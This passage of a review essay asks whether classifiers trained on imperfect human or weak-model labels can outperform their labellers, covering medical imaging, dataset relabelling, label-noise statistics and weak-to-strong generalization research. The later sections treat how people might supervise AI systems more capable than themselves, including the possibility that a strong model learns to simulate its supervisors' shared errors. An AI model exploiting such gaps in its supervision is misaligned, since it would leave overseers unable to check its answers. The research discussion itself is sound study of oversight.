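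Later checks have mainly covered the scoring of sleep stages. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* compiles 20 validation studies of six such programs. In one study, of patients with disorders of excessive sleepiness, the Stanford program's agreement with human scoring was 0.747, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rival program scored 0.755. These figures do not test the narcolepsy detector. The French and Chinese results are better evidence for that, though they were obtained by the detector's own developers. *Identifying time‐resolved features of nocturnal sleep characteristics of narcolepsy using machine learning* (Vilela, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to use night-time signs to distinguish narcolepsy from similar disorders, and *Nocturnal features and daytime characteristics in narcolepsy* (Schlafly, Karas and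 colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable such signs are.

Staging is also hardest for people with narcolepsy. The original networks agreed with technicians on about 69 per cent of segments from these patients and 77 per cent from comparable patients without narcolepsy. In *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine‐tuning*, Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues raised a different network's score from 0.72 to 0.75 on the same agreement scale by training it further on patients with sleepiness disorders. It is unclear whether such improvements would help a detector that depends partly on the network's uncertainty.

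### Sex from the back of the eye

Two well-known medical findings are stronger evidence for unseen cues, but their labels did not come from people judging the images. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients, labelled with facts about the patients such as their age, sex and blood pressure.

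The network identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups. AUC here is the chance that the network gives a random man a higher "maleness" score than a random woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites psychophysical evidence that eye doctors cannot identify sex from retinal images better than chance.

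Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) remarked in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their model's accuracy was 86.5 per cent and fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere.

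People can see parts of the cue if they know where to look, though nobody had noticed it before. Eye doctors examined maps of the image regions that had influenced a network, and the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas have, on average, a more oval disc, stronger green and blue tones, and one artery running closer to the centre of vision. A simple formula based on measurements like these reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. This is well below the networks' 0.97, so the networks probably use other cues as well.

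If eye doctors had labelled the retinal photographs by looking at them, and their guesses were unrelated to the patient's sex, they would have labelled men's and women's retinas "male" equally often. A classifier trained on a million such guesses would learn nothing about sex. The patient records provide useful labels because the people who filled them in knew the patients. This is like the earlier case in which labellers see something hidden from the classifier. Someone labelling dog photographs sees only the photograph.

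### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including those from hospitals that had not supplied training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. According to the paper, radiologists widely but tacitly believe that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible. That belief is weaker evidence than a test of radiologists would be, although it would be surprising if they had all overlooked a strong cue.

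The team looked for an ordinary explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the bone-density information left the AUC at 0.96 in one collection. One ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole, and even images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels did better than guessing.

The evidence from heart ultrasound is less clear. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate on race and did not transfer well between institutions. It attributed much of the race prediction to known differences between the patient groups. This does not refute the X-ray result, since the images are of a different type, but it is a reason not to assume that every medical image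 contains the cue.

An experiment in the preprint bears more directly on what human labels can teach. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze everything except its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. The disease labels came from radiologists' reports, but the reports may not explain this result, because a network trained without disease labels to tell which X-rays belonged to the same patient reached 0.83. Information about race may therefore survive in almost any network that represents X-rays in detail. The new layer also needed race labels, and its success does not show that the original network used race to detect disease.

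### Existence and transmission

A classifier can become more accurate than its labellers by using cues they don't see only if such cues exist and the classifier can learn them from the labels of people who don't use them.

| Finding | Source of the labels | Cue that people miss | Learned from human judgements of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | people | yes, though it may be part of a visible one | yes |
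| Networks trained on relabelled photographs | a program | the same cues | no |
| Sleep-stage probabilities | technicians | no; the gain is in detail that single labels omit | yes |
| Narcolepsy detector | diagnoses | partly; doctors knew that stages mix | no |
| Sex from retinal photographs | patient data | yes, until someone measured it | no |
| Race from X-rays | patients' own reports | yes, as far as radiologists know | no |

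Only the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is relevant to both halves of the question. The people who labelled its data presumably ignored faint pixel patterns, yet it learned to depend on them. The argument that a classifier should give no weight to a cue its labellers didn't use depends on the classifier having unlimited data and recognising ears as reliably as people do, and this network met neither condition.

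But people also labelled the test photographs, so the 95.3 per cent measures agreement with human labels. The experiment did not test whether the invisible cues can find dogs that people miss. The cues may be poorly suited to that task, because blur would probably destroy a pattern that a change of one per cent per pixel can reverse.

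## Do classifiers trained on human labels beat the labellers when the truth is known?

Classifiers trained on human labels are often more accurate than the people who supplied the labels. But most of these comparisons use another, more careful set of human labels as the answer key, so a classifier can be marked correct for repeating people's mistakes.

Suppose 80 per cent of the photographs in a test set are labelled correctly. A perfect classifier agrees with only those labels, so it scores 80 per cent. Now suppose everybody gives the same wrong label to a tenth of the photographs, and the remaining errors are random. A classifier that always gives the consensus answer matches the correct labels and the shared errors, so it scores 90 per cent, higher than the perfect classifier, although it is wrong about one photograph in ten. If all the errors were shared, it would score 100 per cent.

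Random labelling errors do less damage. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) work out how they affect a comparison between two classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question. The comparison depends only on the photographs where the classifiers disagree, and exactly one classifier is right about each of these. If every label is right with probability q, it matches the right classifier's answer with probability q and the other's with probability 1 − q. The measured gap is therefore 2q − 1 times the true gap. With q at 0.8, a lead of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6, but the better classifier still scores higher on average.

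The measured ranking of two classifiers can reverse if labels are less reliable on the photographs that only the better classifier gets right. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 15 per cent of the photographs, and only the worse one is right on 5 per cent, so the true gap is 10 points. If labels are right 55 per cent of the time in the larger group and 95 per cent in the smaller, the measured gap is (0.55 − 0.45) × 15 − (0.95 − 0.05) × 5 = −3 points, and the worse classifier appears to win. A larger test set makes this wrong result more likely.

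Collecting several labels per photograph would help here, because when each person is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority of a large enough group is nearly always right. This is an exception to Dorner and Hardt's main result that someone choosing between two classifiers on a fixed budget should usually buy one label each for more photographs.

### Accuracy inferred from agreement

People who are usually right also usually agree with one another, so their rate of agreement carries some information about their accuracy even when nobody has an answer key. In the simplest case, two labellers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

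p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 0.8, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time, so they agree 68 per cent of the time. Working backwards from an agreement rate a gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2,

so 68 per cent agreement implies that p is 0.8. An accuracy of 0.2 would produce the same agreement, so the estimate also assumes that people are right more often than not.

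*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) extends this idea to any number of labellers and possible answers. The extended method doesn't give an exact figure, but it puts an upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy and a lower limit on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower limit is higher than the labellers' upper limit, the classifier must be more accurate than the average labeller.

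For the upper limit, Xu and colleagues assume that one labeller being right does not make another less likely to be right. Two labellers are then both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, and they agree at least as often as they are both right. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. For 68 per cent agreement, the limit is 82.5 per cent, a little above the true accuracy of 80 per cent. The guaranteed version of the limit also counts each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes it looser when there are few labellers. In practice, they mostly leave those terms out.

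The lower limit on the classifier's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the labellers' combined answer, such as a majority vote. Some of that agreement may be repeated mistakes, so Xu and colleagues assume that when the combined answer is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. Under this assumption, it should correct at least as many mistakes as it repeats, and the rate of agreement does not overstate its accuracy.

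The number of people who contribute to the combined answer matters. In the example, a perfect classifier would score 80 per cent against one person's labels, below the limit of 82.5, so the method could not recognise it as superhuman. The majority of three such labellers is right 89.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect classifier would score 89.6 per cent against it and pass.

### How shared errors distort the estimate

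Labellers who make the same mistakes agree more often, so estimates based on agreement overstate their accuracy. In the test set described at the start, everybody mislabels the same tenth of the photographs and makes random slips on one in nine of the others. Each labeller is still right 80 per cent of the time, but two labellers agree on 82 per cent of the photographs, instead of the 68 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. The simple formula therefore gives an accuracy of 90 per cent.

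By itself, that error would only make Xu and colleagues' test stricter, because it raises the limit a classifier has to exceed. The classifier's side of the test has a more serious problem. Suppose that 30 per cent of photographs are misleading, and that each labeller is right about 40 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. Their average accuracy is 75 per cent. Two labellers agree on 73 per cent of the photographs, which puts the limit at about 85 per cent. A classifier that copies the consensus of a large crowd agrees with it 100 per cent of the time, so it passes. But the consensus is wrong about every misleading photograph and right about the others, so the classifier's accuracy is only 70 per cent, which is lower than the average labeller's.

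In their 2021 preprint, Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on two tasks with known answers. They generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured objects and asked ten paid workers which colour, or which shape, was the most common. The workers were right 84 per cent of the time on average about colours and 54 per cent about shapes. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, a weak classifier was right 58 per cent of the time and a strong one 89 per cent, so the assumption held. However, these classifiers had apparently learned from generated pictures labelled with the correct answers, so they could not pick up the workers' mistakes. The assumption is most likely to fail when a classifier does learn those mistakes.

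The preprint then applies the method to published results on two language tasks: judging how positive a sentence from a film review is, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Limit for the average annotator | Stricter, guaranteed limit | Best model's agreement with the combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two possible answers | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
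| Film reviews, five possible answers | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Pairs of sentences | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

Two of the three best models pass. Allowing for chance in the choice of test examples, Xu and colleagues put their confidence at more than 99.9 per cent for the sentence pairs but only about 62 per cent for the two-answer film reviews. These models only had to beat the average annotator, which is the weak standard, and a model can do that by averaging out random errors. Pretraining probably helped, since the older networks without it all fell short of the limits. Both results assume that the models did not learn the annotators' shared mistakes, which nobody can check without some true answers. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few wherever possible.

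### CIFAR-10, labelled again

CIFAR-10 allows a direct comparison because paid workers later gave each of its training images three new labels. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained thirteen classifiers on the new labels for 40,000 of these images, then compared the classifiers with the workers on another 10,000, using CIFAR-10's original labels as the answer key.

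| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers, one label per photograph (three sets) | 81.9%, 82.4%, 82.8% |
| Network with ordinary training | 85.0% |
| All thirteen classifiers | 84.5% to 89.95% |
| Majority vote of the three labels | 90.97% |

All thirteen classifiers were more accurate than each of the three sets of labels. Twelve used training methods designed to cope with wrong labels, and the other was a network with ordinary training. None of them beat the majority vote. In the terms set out earlier, they meet the weak standard but not the medium one. Beating the best of the three sets does not quite meet the strong standard, because each set probably contains the work of many people, and the most careful of them may have done much better than 82.8 per cent.

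Combining three votes per photograph therefore raised accuracy more than the classifiers did, and averaging is enough to explain the classifiers' lead. A classifier could have reached higher accuracy with these labels, since Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier, described earlier, got about 95.7 per cent of CIFAR-10's separate test photographs right with even worse ones.

In Liu and colleagues' figures, the majority vote mislabelled 9.03 per cent of the photographs. Either the vote or the ordinary network labelled 97.13 per cent correctly, so both were wrong on 2.87 per cent. The network therefore correctly labelled 6.16 per cent that the vote got wrong, or about two thirds of the vote's mistakes. This resembles what Cunningham predicted, but a majority of three is still wrong by chance fairly often, and a vote of thirty people might have corrected most of the same photographs.

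Some evidence counts against the idea that the networks had found signs that people miss. Liu and colleagues used another set of labels, from at least 47 people per photograph, to sort the photographs by how much people disagreed. Both the classifiers and the workers did worse on the photographs that divided people. A classifier that used entirely separate cues should have had less trouble with them. But the classifiers' mistakes were more like one another's than like people's, even when the classifiers had learned from different sets of labels. The networks' priors therefore affect which mistakes they make, but the comparison does not show that those priors made them more accurate than a large crowd would be.

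The labels used to score classifiers on CIFAR-10 also come from people. As Dorner and Hardt mention, the dataset's creators checked labels that other people had first supplied, so a classifier is marked wrong whenever it correctly classifies an image whose label the creators got wrong.

### ImageNet, labelled again

ImageNet's original labels were search terms that people had only confirmed. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 pictures in its validation set, which researchers use for testing. They asked whether models trained on ImageNet had become more accurate than its original labels.

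Beyer and colleagues first collected label suggestions from a range of models. They kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people each saw up to eight suggested labels together and marked which ones applied. The researchers combined these answers using a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability. A picture could have several correct labels, and they dropped the 3,163 pictures that had none.

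Each model was compared with the original labels on the pictures where the two differed and the new labels supported only one of them. The new labels usually supported the original label over early models, but they supported the best recent models in more than half of these cases. A combination of the three best models matched one of the new labels on 91.2 per cent of the pictures. The best recent models had therefore overtaken the original labels, which already combined several people's answers and came from the same procedure as the models' training data.

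One example in the paper suggests how this can happen. A picture of a school bus had the label "passenger car". People asked only whether it shows a passenger car may well say yes, so asking more people the same question would not correct the label. But ImageNet also contains many pictures that the search engine found under "school bus", and a classifier that treats similar pictures alike will label this one "school bus" too. Averaging across similar pictures can therefore correct mistakes that averaging across people cannot, because the people who judged one picture may share an error that the people who judged the similar pictures did not. The classifier doesn't need to detect anything that people overlook, since anyone who compares the two labels can see that "school bus" is better.

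Some of the models' progress came from learning which object the labelling procedure tended to select, which raises the score on the original labels without making the answers more correct. For example, a picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, but the original label names only one of these objects. Picking at random among the correct answers would match the original label for that class about 30 per cent of the time, while two of the best models matched it 71 per cent of the time. Each extra percentage point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 of a point on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

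Models also had some influence on the new answer key. People chose mainly among labels that models had suggested, and nobody checked the roughly 25,000 pictures on which all the models agreed with the original label. Any mistake that the original label and all the models shared stayed in the key.

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a fuller revision, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through the whole ImageNet validation set, using revised class definitions and drawing a box around each object. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the pictures had more than one correct label, and that 3.8 per cent showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, the measured accuracy of models trained on ImageNet rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, while that of general models that handle both images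 and text rose by 5 to 6 points. One would expect this difference if the models trained on ImageNet had learned some of the habits behind its old labels, which would have raised their scores when they were tested against those labels.

A model can catch mistakes made by trained annotators. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators looked again at difficult pictures where the answer from GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, had differed from theirs. In about half the cases, they accepted its answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o was not trained on these annotators' labels, so the study does not show a classifier beating its own labellers. The answers they accepted also relied on signs they could see, since they recognised on a second look that the model was right. If people must approve the answer key, a model can get credit for detecting something they overlooked, but not for using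 a sign they cannot see.

The revision includes one picture whose label was corrected using information from outside the image. It was originally labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. A reverse image search led to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah, so Volkov and colleagues changed the label to "sidewinder". A large collection of pictures with labels checked this way would be a much better test of whether classifiers recognise what people miss.

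### Eye photographs and specialists

In medicine, a committee of specialists can provide a better answer key than the doctors who labelled the training data. Doctors use photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. In the data that Guan and colleagues used, two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4 per cent of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave the same grade both times in 70.7 per cent of cases.

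Guan and colleagues trained a network on 126,522 photographs graded by eye doctors or final-year trainees. Three retina specialists graded each of the 3,547 test photographs and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues removed those specialists' gradings from the training data, so the network could not have learned their individual grading habits.

| What the network learned to predict | Disagreement with the specialists |
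|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Each doctor's opinion separately, then averaged equally | 21.86% |
| The same, with more weight on more useful doctors | 20.58% |
| The same, with weights that depend on the photograph | 20.63% |

The improvement in the first three rows comes from better use of the doctors' opinions. Predicting each doctor's grades separately keeps information that averaging loses, such as whether a high grade came from a doctor who often gives high grades. The last row is a small test of whether some doctors were much better at certain kinds of photograph. If they had been, weights that varied with the photograph should have helped, but they made no difference. Guan and colleagues think such weights might help with doctors whose abilities and working conditions differ more.

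The paper does not report how often individual doctors agreed with the specialists, so it does not directly establish that the network beat them. Xu and colleagues' limit puts the doctors' average accuracy at roughly 74 per cent at most, since the square root of their agreement rate, 0.554, is 0.744. The best network agreed with the specialists on 79.4 per cent of the test photographs, and the simplest one on 76.2 per cent. Both figures are above the limit, but the doctors' agreement rate comes from different photographs. If the test set contained more healthy eyes, which are probably easier to grade, the doctors might have agreed more often on it, which would raise the limit.

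Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, examined how different ways of settling disagreements between graders affect both the answer key and the trained model. They note that discussion until full consensus is usually considered the best way. They also compared their algorithm directly with individual American doctors on the same disease and got a more modest result, with the algorithm performing about as well as the doctors. A direct comparison deserves more weight than a limit calculated from other photographs, so the eye studies give stronger evidence that a classifier can match a typical doctor than that it can beat one.

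Averaging could account for either result. Doctors who contradict their own earlier grade three times in ten make many random errors, and a network can average these out without detecting anything in the retina that the doctors cannot. If the network did detect a sign of disease that none of the three specialists recognises, the answer key could not show this, because the key is their consensus.

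### Cropland in Maine

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, September 2026) compared a classifier with its own training labels, using people as the judges. The classifier was trained to tell cultivated from uncultivated land in the US state of Maine. Its labels came from the Cropland Data Layer, a map that the US Department of Agriculture produces every year. A computer program makes this map from satellite images, after training on farmers' reports of what they grow. The classifier therefore did not learn from human labels, but the case is similar because its training labels were also mostly right, with some errors.

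For each 10-metre square of land, the classifier received 64 numbers that AlphaEarth, a pretrained model from Google DeepMind, had computed from a year of satellite observations. Mughees and colleagues fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to about 8.6 million labelled squares. They picked 385 random points in a separate area of roughly 11 by 9 kilometres. Two of the researchers independently judged from detailed aerial and satellite images whether each point was cultivated, without seeing the official map. They agreed on 351 points. For the other 34, they used the more confident judgement, except for six ties in confidence, which they re-examined together.

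| Source of the answer | Agreement with the two interpreters' consensus |
|---|---|
| Official map, which supplied the training labels | 91.7% |
| Random forest trained on those labels | 95.3% |
| TerraMind, a larger model also trained for this task | 93.5% |

The random forest was right and the map wrong at 22 points, and the reverse was true at 8. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time. The random forest gained most on cultivated land, where the map was weakest. The interpreters judged that 69 per cent of the points marked as cultivated on the official map were cultivated, compared with 86 per cent of those that the random forest classified as cultivated. TerraMind's smaller lead over the map could easily be due to chance.

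These results do not show that the random forest beat the interpreters. Each of the 34 disputed points was settled in favour of one of the two interpreters, so on average each interpreter matched the final consensus on 351 + 17 = 368 of the 385 points, or 95.6 per cent. That is almost exactly the random forest's score, although the interpreters had an advantage because the consensus came from their own answers.

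Mughees and colleagues attribute the result to averaging, in which the correct labels on similar squares outweigh an isolated wrong one. The map's coarser grid probably adds errors of this kind, because each of its cells gives a single label to nine of the classifier's squares, even where the cell straddles the edge of a field. Pretraining made the averaging easier. A very simple rule, which compares each square with the average cultivated and the average uncultivated square, matched 90.2 per cent of the official labels in other parts of Maine. AlphaEarth's numbers therefore already placed similar kinds of land close together before the classifier was trained.

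Mughees and colleagues caution that if the official map consistently misclassified a whole type of land, the classifier would learn that mistake, and they cannot tell from their data how much of the map's error is of this kind. If the map had marked all of Maine's large blueberry barrens as uncultivated, for example, the training data would have paired similar satellite readings with the same wrong label, and training on 8.6 million squares would only have reinforced the error.

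## What happens when a capable pretrained model is trained on poor labels?

A pretrained model can become much more accurate than the labels it learns from, because it has already learned much of what the task requires. The Maine classifier benefited from this on a small scale, since AlphaEarth had already placed similar kinds of land close together. Developers of large language models first train them on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune them by continuing to train them on labels for a particular task. Before fine-tuning, a model may already distinguish true statements from false ones better than its labellers do. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction the developer wants.

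A capable pretrained model can often become more accurate than the poor labels it is trained on. Suppose a model can already sort photographs by whether they show a dog, with 95 per cent accuracy, or by whether they show an outdoor scene, which in this collection is unrelated to dogs. It is then fine-tuned on 100 labels, "dog" or "no dog", of which 30 are wrong at random. Sorting by dogs matches about 68 of the labels, and sorting by scene matches about 50. If fine-tuning produces a classifier that sorts by dogs because that matches more labels, it will be right 95 per cent of the time, even though only 70 per cent of its labels were correct.

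This is less safe when people share the same errors. A model trained on a great deal of human writing could act as the human simulator described earlier, and if most people make the same 30 errors, the simulator's answers would match nearly all 100 labels.

Pretraining also means that only the last stage of training uses human labels alone. The earlier data may include textbooks, measurements, and even correct answers to the questions that the labellers later get wrong. If the classifier is more accurate than its labellers, that is partly because of this earlier data. Still, pretraining is probably the most realistic source of the better prior that Cunningham's argument requires.

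### Small models as supervisors

Most later work starts from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable system. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model, the student, becomes more accurate than the small one that labelled its data.

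"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. The paper then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. To see how well the large model could do, it fine-tuned another copy on correct labels and called that copy's performance the strong ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

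Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

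| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no language questions, 22 datasets | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | PGR falls | supervisors of intermediate size |
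| Reward modelling | about 10%, and almost never over 20% | little change | extra training on the chatbot's replies |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but by widely varying amounts. In the chess task, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, so the "correct" labels were human preferences. A high PGR on that task would show that the student had recovered human judgement from a poor copy of it, but could not show that it had surpassed that judgement.

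Burns and colleagues do not establish why training on poor labels worked so much better for language tasks than for reward modelling. One likely reason is that the largest models needed little training to do the language tasks. On many of these tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

For chess, it helped to increase model size in smaller steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This method gave little benefit on language questions and none in reward modelling.

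### Letting the student disagree

The most effective change on language questions was the confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own answer when the label contradicts it. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the value that training pulls the student towards as

target = (1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1),

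with α usually set to 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the student thinks it is true. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, so it would learn to answer "false". With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which still means "true".

This raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether right or wrong.

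The confidence loss addresses students' tendency to gradually learn their supervisor's mistakes, which Burns and colleagues saw in ordinary fine-tuning. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

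In many cases, the student also agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models.

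The team also tested how weak labels change the large model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier fitted to these activations with correct labels was right 72 per cent of the time. When the team first fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier for a linear classifier to extract, although the weakly trained model's own answers were less accurate than 78 per cent.

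### Would human labels work as well?

Burns and colleagues give several reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. A language model learns from human text what people tend to think and say, so human mistakes may be easy for it to imitate. Its pretraining doesn't teach it to imitate a small model's mistakes in the same way. People and small models also make different kinds of mistakes, and the kind of mistake probably affects how readily a student model copies it. As a check, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds label data for a strong model.

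Their second concern is that the pretraining text came from people who could already answer many of the test questions, so the student may simply have read the answers. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to bring out with labels, because the student would never have seen anyone state it.

An experiment with images partly answers the second concern. The students were pretrained on unlabelled images, using a method called DINO, and then trained on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. They cannot have learned the answers during pretraining, because it included no class names, but the supervisor was again a program rather than a person.

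### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

A weak supervisor is a fixed program, so if it mislabels an input, it gives that input the same wrong label every time. Its mistakes are therefore not random in the sense used for voting. Lang and colleagues, whose film-review rule appeared earlier, explain how a student can still correct them.

Lang and colleagues' argument has two conditions. The first, which they call expansion, is that wrongly labelled examples have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text or pictures that the student represents in a similar way. The second is that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label will then also give that answer for the correctly labelled neighbours, contradicting their labels.

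A simplified calculation shows when copying mistakes stops paying. Take all the examples of one class, and let α be the share with wrong labels. Suppose the student copies a share u of those wrong labels, and their neighbours make up more than c × u of the correctly labelled examples. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, copying lets it match αu more labels but makes it contradict more than c(1 − α)u others. Copying can therefore improve the match only if

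c < α / (1 − α).

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, the limit for c is 0.25. If c is 0.8 and the student copies half of the mistakes, then in every 100 labels it matches 10 more but contradicts more than 32 others. Training therefore favours the correct answers, even though nobody has corrected any labels.

Lang and colleagues assume only that the student treats neighbouring examples alike on average. Earlier proofs of this type assumed that it does so for every pair, which isn't true of real students. Lang and colleagues also apply the reasoning to examples that the supervisor left unlabelled, whose answers can come from labelled neighbours, and they show that Blum and Mitchell's result on co-training is a special case.

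Pretraining affects which labelling errors a model can correct, because it affects which examples the model represents as similar. Suppose labellers label every small dog "no dog". If the model represents small dogs close to large ones, these labels conflict with those of many neighbouring examples, and the model may correct them. If it represents small dogs close to cats, the neighbouring examples are also labelled "no dog", and the model will learn the mistake.

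### What the student cannot express

A different theory measures the gain by how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose the labels are numbers, and the student can learn only weighted sums of features it already has. Training finds the weighted sum closest to the supervisor's labels. If the truth is also such a sum, Pythagoras's theorem gives

supervisor's error = student's error + disagreement between the two,

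where each term is an average squared difference. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit this relation to a 2024 paper by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error must be 3. The student gains exactly because there is a part of the supervisor's error that it cannot express. A developer could even measure the gain without any correct answers.

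The calculation fails if the truth is partly outside what the student can express. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor and student, so the disagreement is 1 in both. In the first, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. In the second, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The student drops the same part of the supervisor's answer each time, but that part was correct in the first situation and wrong in the second. A developer can't determine which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much is available.

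Li and Cai mainly study how to choose between several weak supervisors. The most accurate one may not be the best choice, because a student may discard one supervisor's errors and inherit another's. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if the supervisors' error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student's error could not fall below 2 even with correct labels. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it discarded the larger part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it discarded the smaller.

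Something similar could happen with human labellers. Suppose one labeller makes random slips on 20 per cent of photographs, and another makes no slips but misses every small dog, and so mislabels 10 per cent. The second labeller is more accurate, but the first one's labels would probably train a better classifier if there were enough photographs, because a classifier can average out random slips but can easily learn to miss small dogs.

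In Li and Cai's simulations, a supervisor's accuracy was a poor guide to the student's results when the supervisors' errors had a strong pattern. The correlation between ranking supervisors by accuracy and ranking them by the student's results was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. A few correct labels can improve the choice of supervisor, because choosing among five supervisors requires estimating at most four unknown numbers, however many features the student has. These results cover linear learners and squared error, and all the experiments used artificial data, so it is unclear how often the problem arises with large networks.

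### Early correction and overtraining

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can learn a cue its supervisor cannot use. The paper's artificial inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network, which cannot use the hard signals because each one appears equally often with a positive and a negative sign, and these cancel out in a weighted sum. The student has a second layer, so different units can respond to each sign.

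In the simulation, 40 per cent of inputs had only easy signals, 30 per cent had both easy and hard signals, and 30 per cent had only hard ones. The supervisor was nearly always right about the first two groups and guessed on the third, so its expected accuracy was 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 85 per cent, and it scored 85.1 per cent.

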